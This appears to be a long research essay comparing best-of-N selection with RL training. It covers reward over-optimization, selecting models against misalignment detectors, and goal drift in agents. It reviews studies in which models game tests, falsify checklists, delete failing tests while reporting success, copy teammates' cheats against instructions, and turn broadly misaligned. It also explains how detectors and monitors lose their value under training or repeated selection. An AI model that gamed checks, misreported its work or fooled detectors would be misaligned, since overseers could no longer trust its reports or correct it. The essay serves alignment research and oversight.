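|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 5.9 |
| Training that raises only ratings | 3.24 | 0 | 8.2 |
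| Training that raises quality 0.6 times as much as ratings | 3.24 | 1.94 | 5.2 |
| Training that raises both equally | 3.24 | 3.24 | 6.6 |
| Training that raises ratings and lowers quality | 3.24 | −1.00 | 12.0 |

Jenner didn't claim to know which kind of shift RLHF produces, but worried that a network might have partly separate mechanisms for producing true answers and for producing highly rated ones, and that training might strengthen only the second.

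Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, described a model in which this can happen. It has three modules. Module A tries to be both true and persuasive, B tries to be true without affecting persuasiveness, and C tries to be persuasive without affecting truth. For each answer, the modules produce random numbers a, b and c, and the model combines them using weights that add up to 1:

truth = w_A × a + w_B × b

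persuasiveness = w_A × a + w_C × c

Suppose the weights start equal, each module's output has a standard deviation of 1, and the outputs average 1 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. Ordinary answers average 0.67 for truth and 1 for persuasiveness. Choosing the most persuasive of 36 answers raises average persuasiveness to 2 and average truth to 1.17. Reinforcement learning that rewards persuasiveness and can change only the three weights will put all the weight on C, which adds the most persuasiveness, so average persuasiveness again reaches 2 but average truth falls to 0.

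With different numbers, training does better. If A's output averages 2 and C's averages 1, best-of-36 raises truth from 1 to 1.5, while training puts all the weight on A and raises truth to 2. Training amplifies whatever causes high scores, which may or may not be what we want. Marks thought the example showed little beyond that point, and doubted that it explains the over-optimization seen in RLHF, since best-of-N over-optimizes too.

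### Training as a reweighting

Shlegeris replied that KL-regularized reinforcement learning, at its optimum, also reweights the original model's answers, giving answers with the same score the same multiplier. Best-of-N treats answers with the same score equally too. If 70% of the original model's answers with a score of 8 are good, 70% of them will still be good after either method. The third step of davidad's argument therefore fails for any policy that reaches this optimum.

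Both examples support this. In the two-curve example, the optimum is the row where quality rises 0.6 times as much as ratings, because it reaches the higher rating with the least KL divergence. Raising only ratings takes three more nats. In the three-module example, a policy free to reweight answers in any way would reach a persuasiveness of 2 with a truth of 1.17, the same as best-of-36.

Marks's model can't do this because no setting of its three weights produces the reweighted distribution. Paul Christiano pointed this out and argued that, with a KL penalty, such a mismatch can arise only when the model can't represent that distribution. He thought that without a penalty, the comparison depends on the details of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Marks replied that real networks may not be able to represent the reweighted distribution very well either.

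Two policies can differ in safety even if their answers at any given score are equally good, because they spread their answers over the scores differently. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and compare best-of-1,000 with a tilted policy that has the same average score, 3.24. If answers scoring above 4 exploit a flaw in the scorer, the tilted policy gives such an answer 22% of the time and best-of-1,000 does so 3% of the time. If the flaw instead affects answers scoring between 3 and 3.5, the tilted policy gives one 20% of the time and best-of-1,000 does so 53% of the time. This supports a narrower claim Shlegeris made later in the thread, that nobody can say which method is worse at a given reward without knowing how score and true value are related.

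Lawrence Chan, who gave the earlier example of a single adversarial sentence with an enormous score, agreed with Shlegeris only for proxies without huge upward errors. Chan also noted that each method is optimal against a particular kind of worst case. Quantilizers, which best-of-N approximates, get the highest score among policies that limit how much they can increase any possible cost. KL-regularized reinforcement learning is optimal against the worst reward function among those close enough to the proxy.

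### Whether trained models reach the optimum

The reweighting reply applies to a policy that has reached the optimum of an objective with a KL penalty. Shlegeris was not fully satisfied with the reply for this reason and wanted an argument that didn't rely on the penalty. davidad felt only "slightly better" about RLHF after learning that OpenAI used such a penalty, because a weak penalty does little to protect the correlations and a very strong one makes the model unresponsive to feedback.

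A developer can check how close training came. According to *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the quantity

r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

is the same for every answer to a prompt when the policy is optimal. The check needs only scores and the probabilities that the two models give to some sampled answers, and another model can supply the samples. In the two-curve example, training that raised only ratings would fail this check. Among answers with equal ratings, the quantity would be higher for the better ones, because training had made them relatively less likely. The developer would see the variation without having to measure quality.

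Without a KL penalty, the training objective no longer favors keeping the model's original mix of strategies. Suppose a model can pass a set of tests with three strategies, which it uses in 5%, 3% and 2% of its answers. Filtering for answers that pass gives a mix of 50%, 30% and 20%, and so does optimal training with a very small KL penalty. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that without the penalty, the policy collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start, which here means the first one. If only the first strategy exploits a gap in the tests, all of the trained model's answers would exploit it, compared with half of the filtered answers. If only the third does, the trained model would stop using it, but a fifth of the filtered answers would still exploit the gap.

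*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this kind of collapse to maximizing average reward. The KL penalty only counteracts it, so developers must tune the penalty carefully. The paper's alternative divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, which removes the advantage of outcomes that are already common.

Trained models often lose variety. *Conditioning Predictive Models* takes this as a sign that they depart from the theoretical optimum, and suggests they might also do so in more troubling ways. One of its examples is a model trained to avoid harm that refuses even innocent requests. The essay considers it plausible but uncertain that RLHF produces something equivalent to the original model under some condition, such as "this is a very helpful AI." Even then, the reward may fit several conditions equally well, including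 "this is an AI pretending to be helpful."

A loss of variety is weak evidence that training failed to reach the optimal policy. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that under common settings, such as a weak KL penalty and equal rewards for all correct answers, the optimal policy itself lacks variety. For example, if the original model uses one correct method 99 times as often as another and both earn the same reward, the optimal policy keeps the ratio at 99 to 1.

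Research on reasoning models gives indirect evidence on whether selecting is safer than changing the weights. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) describes growing evidence that reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards mostly concentrates probability on reasoning the original model already produces. Power sampling tries to get a similar effect without any reward by raising each answer's probability to a power and renormalizing. With a power of 4, two answers at 60% and 40% move to 84% and 16%. When Talwar and colleagues trained models to match such a distribution closely, the gains were noisy and limited to certain models and tasks.

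*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) found that training 4-billion-parameter models on task rewards consistently did better than making their likely answers likelier. On difficult competition mathematics, power sampling did worse than ordinary sampling. The reward evidently matters, but none of these experiments tested whether answers with equal scores keep their relative probabilities, as the reweighting reply requires.

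Conditional training targets a filtered distribution from the start. A developer labels text with its rating, trains a model to predict text given the label, and later prompts the model with a good label. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) did this with small GPT-2 models, placing a "good" marker before passages whose score passed a threshold. In the experiments on offensive text, the models averaged 71.4 on eight language-understanding tasks, compared with 72.1 for ordinary training and 58.2 for a method that weighted the training text by its reward.

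*Take 13: RLHF bad, conditioning good*, a forum post written soon after Shlegeris's, argues that conditional training exploits raters less than RLHF if the developer asks for a high score that people still regularly get. Exploitation grows as the requested score becomes more extreme. The post also concedes that conditional training is a harder problem for the model, so performance tends to be worse. So changing the weights can, at least in principle, preserve the correlation, depending on which distribution training aims for and how closely the model matches it.

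### Filtering as hard as training

Some of the replies don't depend on how training behaves. Jenner doubted that davidad's third and fourth steps could both hold if the two methods had to reach the same score, because sufficiently strong filtering also breaks correlations. This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law. In a recent example from *Best-of-Tails* (2026), best-of-N lost accuracy at large N on math problems and multiple-choice exam questions.

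davidad didn't expect extremal failures to matter much, because some of the answers that people approve of most should also be among the most useful. Jenner was less sure. Raters may prefer simple answers because they feel more confident judging them, and the simplest answer that looks right may tend to be false. Even if davidad is correct, the existence of a good answer with the top rating doesn't mean that a filter will return it. If nine in ten of the model's top-rated answers are false, a strong filter will return a false one 90% of the time.

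Rohin Shah expected filtering to have worse extremal problems than training. Training can change how a model produces its answers, while a filter can only reach high scores by selecting increasingly unusual answers. For example, training on programming tests may make a model better at programming, whereas a filter relies on the model producing a high-scoring program by chance.

Jenner also suggested that filtering may seem safer only because people never filter hard enough to match the ratings of a fine-tuned model. According to Chan, reinforcement learning regularly finds sentences so unlikely under the original model that best-of-N would need about e^30 draws, or 10 trillion, to find them. Chan added that best-of-N with that many draws would not be clearly safe either. In the three-module example, if module C's output averaged 5 instead of 2, a filter would need billions of draws to match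 the trained model's persuasiveness.

This objection seems right. A comparison of best-of-16 with a heavily trained model mostly shows that less optimization does less damage. But the limit still has practical value for a developer who uses only best-of-N, because the compute needed for sampling keeps optimization pressure low whether or not the developer is careful.

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, which also came up in the thread, best-of-N and reinforcement learning looked much alike at equal proxy scores. davidad answered that the more worrying gap was between human ratings and what a whole research group would conclude with unlimited time. No experiment in the thread measured that gap for either method.

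Training might also have a safety advantage unrelated to correlations. Shlegeris argued that RLHF is probably better than prompting at bringing out a model's abilities, so a developer could do a given job with a less capable model. In davidad's reconstruction of the argument, this is safer because a weaker model is less likely to be able to turn on its developers successfully. davidad considered the argument valid but was skeptical of several of its premises, including that each alignment method preserves a fixed share of a model's performance. The same argument would favor training over filtering wherever training gets more out of a model than filtering a practical number of draws.

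### Choosing among whole models

davidad compared the case for filtering to the practice of holding out some historical data when training a financial model. An optimizer with free access to the function that will finally judge its work has many more opportunities to overfit to it. In 2025 another forum debate took up this idea for whole models, where the score comes from a test for misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers didn't want.

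In the example at the center of that debate, developers have many ideas for training an aligned model, but only 10% of them work. They also have a detector that passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. The detector is easy to fool, because any misaligned model that fails can be turned into a misaligned model that passes with a very small change to its weights.

Suppose the developers pick an idea at random, train a model, test it, and start again with another random idea if it fails. Out of 100 ideas, ten produce aligned models and 90 produce misaligned ones. Nine of the aligned models pass the test, and so do nine of the misaligned ones. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. About 18% of models pass, so the developers need five or six attempts on average.

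Now suppose they also train the models with a penalty for failing the detector. Gradient descent can avoid this penalty by slightly changing a failing misaligned model so that it passes. If it always does this, all 100 models pass but only ten are aligned, so the detector is useless. Unlike the 50%, this 10% depends on the path that training takes, not just on the setup.

In a second example from the debate, two people each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. The first stops strangers in the street until one can translate a certain sentence into French, and that stranger probably does speak French. The second puts up a poster announcing the prize and the sentence. The next passer-by looks up the translation and collects the money, whether or not they know any French. Both use the same test, but only the second gives people a chance to prepare for it.

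Selection doesn't change the probability that a model that passes the detector is aligned, just as best-of-N doesn't change the probability that an answer with a given score is good. But that probability may already be low. If only 1% of alignment ideas work and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes is aligned about 2% of the time, which is double the original chance but still very low.

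### When to train on the detector

A reply in the same debate argued that developers are sometimes better off training on the detector. By Bayes' rule,

odds that a passing model is aligned = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models)

Training on the detector usually brings the ratio of pass rates closer to 1, but it can also raise the odds that a model is aligned before the test. In the main example, even if training makes every model pass, it is still better than selection if it also raises the share of aligned models from 10% to more than 50%. In the pessimistic case, it would only have to raise the share from 1% to just over 2%.

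The share could rise if the detector shapes a model early on. A weak model may be unable to fake a test that it could easily fake later, so behaving well may be the easiest way for it to pass. If its values then become hard to change, the benefit could last after the test stops working. Knowing that passing and failing models have similar weights isn't enough to predict the result, because it also depends on which of them the rest of the training objective favors.

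Some tests make models less aligned when developers train on them. If a test gives higher scores to models that confess fewer mistakes, a mostly aligned model that reports its small errors will score lower than a misaligned one that never admits any.

If each training run cost $10 billion, retrying until a model passed would cost about $56 billion on average in the main example. Developers who can afford only one run have an 82% chance of getting a model that fails, and they then have to decide whether to use it anyway. For them, improving the share of aligned models may matter more than keeping the detector accurate. Cheap trial runs can also help, because developers can use the detector to learn which ideas tend to fail before they commit to an expensive run.

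The later post *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* concludes that developers should probably include some such proxies in training, and perhaps many. Developers can do this and still keep at least one good detector out of training, but the held-out detector is only useful if they also avoid training on tests that closely resemble it.

### Retrying until a model passes

Training a new model after every failure is the same selection procedure as redrawing answers until one passes, but applied to models. If the attempts are independent and the pass mark is fixed, a model that passes the detector on the tenth attempt is as likely to be aligned as one that passes on the first. In other circumstances, the detector becomes less informative as attempts accumulate.

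The problem is clearest when none of the ideas work. The detector wrongly passes only 10% of misaligned models, but the chance that it passes at least one grows quickly as more are tested.

| Attempts allowed | Chance that some misaligned model passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 50 | 99.5% |

Developers don't know whether they are in this situation. One commenter expected the ideas to succeed or fail largely together, because alignment may be either easy or hard. In an extreme version, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the first attempt is still aligned with probability 50%. If the first model fails and the second passes, the probability is 10%, and if the first two fail and the third passes, it is about 1%. Developers who always keep going until a model passes end up with an aligned one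 only 10% of the time, the same as without the detector.

Choosing the model with the highest score, rather than the first to pass, introduces the problems of best-of-N selection. Suppose that one training run in 100 produces a misaligned model that the detector wrongly gives the top score. If developers train 100 models and choose the highest-scoring one, they will choose a misaligned model of this kind 63% of the time. If they instead accept the first model that passes, and 18% of models pass, they will choose one about 6% of the time.

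In practice, developers also don't draw their ideas at random. They choose each new attempt based on how earlier models scored, which gives the detector some influence over how they build the models. The original example's defenders acknowledged this but pointed out that machine learning researchers routinely choose models by their scores on held-out data, and that overfitting to this data is much less of a problem than overfitting to the training data. That is reassuring for ordinary errors but less so for a detector that is easy to fool, especially if each batch of attempts starts from the previous winner, because the selection then compounds as it does in repeated distillation.

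The kind of alternatives developers select from matters as much as the number. A single training run can save many checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different stages. Suppose 20 late checkpoints are all misaligned in the same way, and each has an independent 10% chance of passing the detector. According to the table, at least one will pass 88% of the time. Developers who choose that checkpoint have found a passing model very close to the failing ones. Gradient descent does the same when it trains against the detector. Retrying works better when attempts differ in ways that could affect the model's goals, such as the training method or data.

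Developers can use a second detector that played no part in the selection to check how informative the first one still is. In the main example, a model that passes two equally accurate detectors with independent errors has a 90% probability of being aligned. If both detectors make the same mistakes, passing the second leaves the probability at 50%.

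## Whether selection can make a model's goals drift

Best-of-N selection doesn't change the model's weights. If the program also carries nothing over from one prompt to the next, earlier selections can't affect later replies, so selection can't cause goal drift (a lasting change in what a model or agent pursues).

The conditions often fail in practice because agents keep conversation histories and shared files, and developers fine-tune new models on the outputs of old ones. Even when they hold, selection can make a system behave as if its goals had changed.

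### A tendency that was already there

Suppose a model follows the rules in 99% of its answers to programming tasks and breaks them in the other 1%, and that the rule-breaking answers always score highest. Best-of-100 returns a rule-breaking answer whenever at least one of the candidates breaks the rules, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. This rate is the same on the first prompt and the millionth, and it falls back to 1% when the developer turns selection off. A user who saw the system before and after the developer switched from one draw to 100 might still think that someone had retrained the model.

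Selection also makes other traits of the rule-breaking answers more common. If half of those answers also misreport which tests they passed, the share of replies with a false report rises from 0.5% to 32%, even if the scorer ignores such reports. Several kinds of misbehavior can therefore increase together, which looks like a change of character. But rule-breaking stays at 1% on prompts where it doesn't affect the score, even with selection on.

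If training made a model copy the selected answers perfectly, the model would break the rules in 63% of its single draws on programming tasks, and its behavior on other prompts could also change.

### Selected outputs that return as context

A language model's answer depends on all the text it receives, including earlier answers and feedback. An agent is a model plus this context, so the agent's behavior can drift while the model's weights stay fixed.

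Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, used GPT-3.5 both to score college application essays and to rewrite them in response to the scores and comments. Over five rounds, the model's scores rose well above human raters' scores, which leveled off and then fell in the last round. A copy of the judge that saw only one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones, so the history shared by the judge and the writer seems to have caused the inflation. The effect was weaker with GPT-4.

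In-context feedback can also produce behavior that independent sampling rarely produces. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) tested models on a task they could complete only by editing a checklist to show unfinished research as done. The small model gpt-4o-mini never did this in 10,000 independent attempts. After seeing its low reward and being asked to reflect and try again, it edited the checklist this way in 2% of conversations. The rate for more capable models reached 97%.

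Zero cases in 10,000 attempts means the rate is probably below 0.03%, so ten independent attempts would include a falsified checklist at most 0.3% of the time. Reflection led to a higher rate because each new attempt depended on the failures before it. So the rule that best-of-N makes no outcome more than N times as likely doesn't apply when a program shows the model its earlier candidates and their scores.

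Many coding agents similarly revise a program repeatedly to improve a measured score. In one experiment, *SpecBench* (2026) found that 73.8% of such optimizations on KernelBench, a set of tasks in speeding up GPU code, raised the proxy score without any real gain.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Selected outputs can also influence other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests, and an honest agent could report the fault instead. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code, usually marked as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it didn't.

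The table shows results from several experiments with one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat reviewed by another AI model, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

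The gap between 94% and 4% probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat. Those teams produced their own records, so the agents who saw cheats were more often working on problems where agents tend to cheat. When Vaid planted the records, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. The starting rate was probably so high because the instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. In another experiment, agents with no teammates' work to read cheated in 30 of 68 cases with that sentence and 4 of 68 without it.

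Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but didn't prevent it. With automatic labels, most agents copied even a rejected cheat, perhaps because they could still learn from it how to pass the faulty test. Best-of-N normally discards the losing candidates, but a system that logs them where later agents can read them could spread cheats that its scorer had rejected.

Vaid also gave agents a second problem, with an empty record, to test whether they would keep cheating. Within the same conversation, 70% of the agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbor to neighbor on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second. The tendency to cheat therefore depended mostly on the text of the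 conversation.

The results also varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems, so the experiments don't show whether exposure to cheating affects other kinds of behavior.

#### When copying grows

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied how reward hacking passes along a chain of agents. They trained small open models to exploit flaws in a testing program, then gave other agents examples of these models' code that had passed the tests. With ten examples from one of the trained models, Claude Opus 4.7 produced confirmed hacks in 85% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. But when GPT-5.5's first attempt failed and it received the test results, it went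 on to hack in 25% of cases.

Whether hacks multiply depends partly on how hard the tasks are. Suppose that a small share x of the passing submissions are hacks, and that each new agent sees k passing submissions. The chance that it sees a hack is about kx. If an agent that sees one hack copies it with probability θ, about kxθ of the new submissions are hacks. If honest attempts pass with probability u, the share of hacks among the new passing submissions is about

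(kθ/u) × x.

With k = 5 and θ = 4%, the share falls to a quarter of its previous value at each step if agents solve 80% of the tasks honestly, and doubles if they solve only 10% honestly. The formula holds only while hacks are rare, and it assumes that agents never hack without an example.

In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents working on hard tasks, one kind of hack became more common even after the trained source was no longer in the chain. Code comments justifying the hack also became more frequent and more persuasive. Each agent handed on only code that had passed the tests. Selection and copying therefore changed the agents' behavior from one step to the next, although their weights stayed the same.

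#### Effects on unrelated questions

Bad examples in the context can affect answers on other subjects. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of risky financial or sports advice and then asked it 64 questions on a range of topics. The share of misaligned replies was 30 to 32 percentage points higher when the advice appeared as examples of how the assistant answers than when the same text appeared as documents to consult. The effect persisted on the 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, illegality or health. Several other models did not show this difference.

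A program that stores its winning answers and shows them to the model as examples uses the riskier of these two formats. But the researchers chose the harmful advice themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often selection would supply harmful examples.

### Measured goal drift in agents

*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured drift in a simulated investment firm. An agent is assigned one goal, either to maximize profits or to minimize its portfolio's carbon emissions, and then sees news and emails that favor the other. The main drift score is how much this pressure lowers the share of its budget that the agent invests according to its assigned goal, so a drop from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2.

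All four models drifted to some extent. When the goal was stated briefly, average scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximize profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimize emissions. More forceful instructions reduced drift considerably. There were also signs that agents imitated patterns in their own history more as it grew longer.

Newer models resist the pressure better but can still inherit drift from another model. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with models from 2025 and found almost no drift over 30 steps, except in the older GPT-4o-mini. They then had the newer models take over after GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and others recognized the right goal but failed to return to it fully. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the experiments.

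Neither study selected among candidate actions, so their results show only how context affects an agent. Context and selection could also combine. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of its candidate steps, and a scorer always ranks those steps highest. The first violation takes about 100 steps on average without selection, but about 13 with best-of-8 at every step. Now suppose that one violation in the history raises the rate among new candidates to 50%. Best-of-8 will then choose a violation 99.6% of the time. Clearing the history would restore the original behavior, but an agent that saved the episode to permanent memory might keep breaking the rule.

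### Selected outputs as training data

Once a developer fine-tunes a model on selected outputs, clearing the context no longer removes those outputs' influence. It then matters whether learning to hack one kind of task also makes the model misbehave elsewhere, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

A prominent example is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 Anthropic paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues. The researchers gave models information about possible hacks, in prompts or training documents, and then trained them with reinforcement learning on hackable coding tasks. In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) summarize the results as strong and consistent misalignment, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious actors. Preventing the hacking was one of three measures that were effective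 against the misalignment.

*School of Reward Hacks*, a 2025 paper by Taylor and colleagues, fine-tuned models on example conversations instead of using reinforcement learning. The tasks were mostly harmless, such as writing a thank-you note for a grader that counts words like "grateful." According to Yudelson and Ivanov, the trained models also hacked more realistic and serious tasks, and some but not all misbehaved in other ways.

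#### Later replications

Attempts to reproduce the Anthropic result with open models have had mixed success. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models usually learned to hack, but they didn't consistently become misaligned more broadly. The worst run in the main experiments, with a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, scored 12.8% for misalignment overall and 65% on the Frame Colleague test. But the same model also became slightly more misaligned in a control run where the hacks didn't work. Two other models became more misaligned just from reading documents about the hacks, before any reinforcement learning, so the hacking itself may explain only part of the effect.

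Yudelson and Ivanov gave their models no such documents. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on various coding tasks that the models could hack. Both models learned to hack them, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. The models also hacked some unfamiliar tasks, but their scores on six tests of broader misalignment stayed near zero, except on one that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. A commenter mentioned several earlier attempts to produce emergent misalignment this way that had failed and gone unpublished, so it may happen less often than published results suggest.

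There is firmer evidence that reward hacking spreads from one exploit to another. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that GPT-OSS models fine-tuned on some exploits used other exploits more often, whether or not anyone asked them to hack, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

Training a model to have good values doesn't necessarily prevent it from later learning to hack. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught the small model gpt-oss-20b a set of principles that included never gaming an evaluation, but it still learned to hack when they rewarded it for hacking. Without the principles, the same training raised the model's hacking rate from 3% to 38% on one set of new coding tasks. Rewarding models for breaking their principles also often weakened a preference for American companies that the earlier training had taught them, which is a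 small but direct example of training on one behavior changing an unrelated preference.

### Whether filtering out the hacks is enough

A developer might try to avoid these effects by removing every hack before fine-tuning. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested this with GPT-4o-mini and coding problems that each included an incorrect test:

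1. They told the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases for the incorrect ones. It hacked 28% of the time.
2. They drew ten answers per problem, selected answers that were not hacks and removed any remaining hacks, which left 146 examples.
3. They fine-tuned the model on these examples without the instruction that had encouraged hacking.

The new model hacked more often than the original on problems of the same kind, even though every program in its training data was honest. The examples also contained the model's reasoning, which the filter ignored. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, and about a third stated an intention to pass them. The new model apparently learned to think about passing the tests without being told to, and this sometimes led it to hack.

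The increase in hacking depended on changing the instructions between sampling and training. When the researchers kept the original instruction in the training data, the hacking rate fell. Ordinary fine-tuning on filtered winners uses the same prompt for sampling and training, so this experiment is not evidence that it increases hacking. The risk arises when a developer samples with special instructions and then trains without them.

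The same examples also increased hacking in GPT-4o. In GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, they reduced it, but by less than training with the instruction kept did. This transfer between models suggests that the cause isn't only subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though they don't visibly express it. Training on the programs alone, without the reasoning, would be a useful test. Azarbal and colleagues say that their mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

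### The missing comparison

None of these experiments applies equal selection pressure through best-of-N and through training, then measures behavior on unrelated tasks. The closest is by McKee-Reid and colleagues, who fine-tuned gpt-4o-mini on high-scoring attempts at a series of tasks that rewarded cheating. They compared two ways of producing those attempts, using the same number of output tokens for each. When the attempts came from repeated reflection, the model altered its own reward function on a new task in two of three runs, though it did so very rarely. When they came from independent tries, it never did, but two of those runs ended early because they produced too few successful attempts. Both methods changed the weights, so the experiment can't separate the effect of selection from that of training.

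A direct test would start with one model and one scorer with known flaws. It would compare best-of-64 from the frozen model with single answers from models trained to reach the same average score and the same share of hacks. If no context carries over, single draws from the frozen model on unrelated tasks must match the original, so any change in the trained models' draws would come from training. The test should also run best-of-64 on the unrelated tasks, because a deployed system would keep selecting there and its scorer might favor the same misbehavior.

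Two more groups would help identify the cause. One would keep the weights frozen but show the model its earlier selected answers. The other would fine-tune the model on answers selected by best-of-64, without reinforcement learning. If the fine-tuned models changed as much on unrelated tasks as models trained by reinforcement learning, learning from the selected answers would be enough to cause the drift.

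## Overseeing search in deployed systems

Several well-known AI products run a model more than once on each request and combine the results. The weights are the same as in the ordinary product, but the answers, and sometimes the risks, differ. The products' developers disclose enough to show that parallel sampling is common, but usually too little for an outsider to work out which policy it induces.

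### What developers disclose

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in April, describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same model as GPT-5.5 with a setting that uses "parallel test time compute." Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a request. OpenAI described the Pro version of GPT-5 the same way in 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a Pro version of that model for some subscription plans. According to OpenRouter, which resells access to models, this version is also the ordinary model with a request setting switched to "pro."

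These descriptions don't give the number of samples or the rule for combining them, so the products may use best-of-N, a vote, or a final step that merges several answers into one. Google's descriptions are similar. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) mentions "parallel thinking" that tests several hypotheses at once, and Google credits parallel reasoning for the successor's score of 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

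Anthropic has been more specific about its selection rule. When it released Claude 4 in 2025, it reported extra best-of-N results on four benchmarks, sampling several answers and picking the best with an internal scoring model. Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code*, a newsletter article, called the presentation arguably misleading because users had no access to the version that earned those scores. For the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* quotes Anthropic on experiments with three ways of choosing an answer: a majority vote, a second copy of the model that checks the work, and a learned scoring function.

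All Hands AI's *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* gives the number of samples and the scorer. The company's coding agent makes five attempts at each software issue. The system discards attempts that fail certain tests, and a trained critic model picks the best of the rest. This raised the success rate from 60.6% with one attempt to 66.4% with five.

### Why testing the weights is not enough

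OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for those of GPT-5.5 Pro, and tests the Pro setting separately where it judges that the setting could affect the risks. Some of those tests show a clear difference. On questions about the practical knowledge needed to create biological threats, GPT-5.5 scored below the expert baseline of 80%, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67%. On a set of biochemistry tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 30.97%, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32% and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.26%. On these tasks, the Pro setting added about five times as many points as the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5.

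Other kinds of test-time compute have similar effects. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, with token budgets ten to 1,000 times the usual ones. Scores kept rising well past the usual budgets on several benchmarks, including ones in mathematics and cybersecurity. Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, so tests at a small fixed budget can increasingly understate what the best models can do. Spreading a budget over parallel attempts worked best on question answering and worst on tasks where an agent works step by step in a software environment. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of capability against compute rather than a single score.

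Those results concern what a system can do, but what it tends to do also depends on the scorer. Suppose that in one of every 100,000 answers, a coding model deletes a failing test and reports that everything passes. A developer who examines 10,000 single answers has a 90% chance of finding no example. The table shows how many such answers users would then receive per million replies.

| N | Scorer ranks the failure first | Scorer is indifferent to it | Scorer ranks it last |
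|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 64 | 640 | 10 | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | 9,950 | 10 | practically 0 |
| 10,000 | 95,000 | 10 | practically 0 |
| 100,000 | 632,000 | 10 | practically 0 |

All three columns of the table use the same weights, but the system that acts also includes the number of samples and the scorer. Testing the weights alone therefore can't show how the columns differ.

Even if a test of 10,000 single answers finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be about three in 10,000. At that rate, if the scorer always ranks a failure first, 1.9% of best-of-64 replies and 26% of best-of-1,000 replies would be failures.

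### Forecasting rare behavior

A developer who knows the average failure rate still can't calculate the rate at a larger N, because failures may be concentrated on a few prompts. Suppose again that one answer in 100,000 is a failure. If every prompt has that failure rate, best-of-1,000 with the worst possible scorer fails on about 1% of prompts. If instead one prompt in 1,000 has a failure rate of 1% and the others never fail, best-of-1,000 with the same scorer almost always fails on the affected prompts, which are only 0.1% of the total. Tests that draw one answer per prompt give the same average failure rate in both cases, no matter how many prompts they cover.

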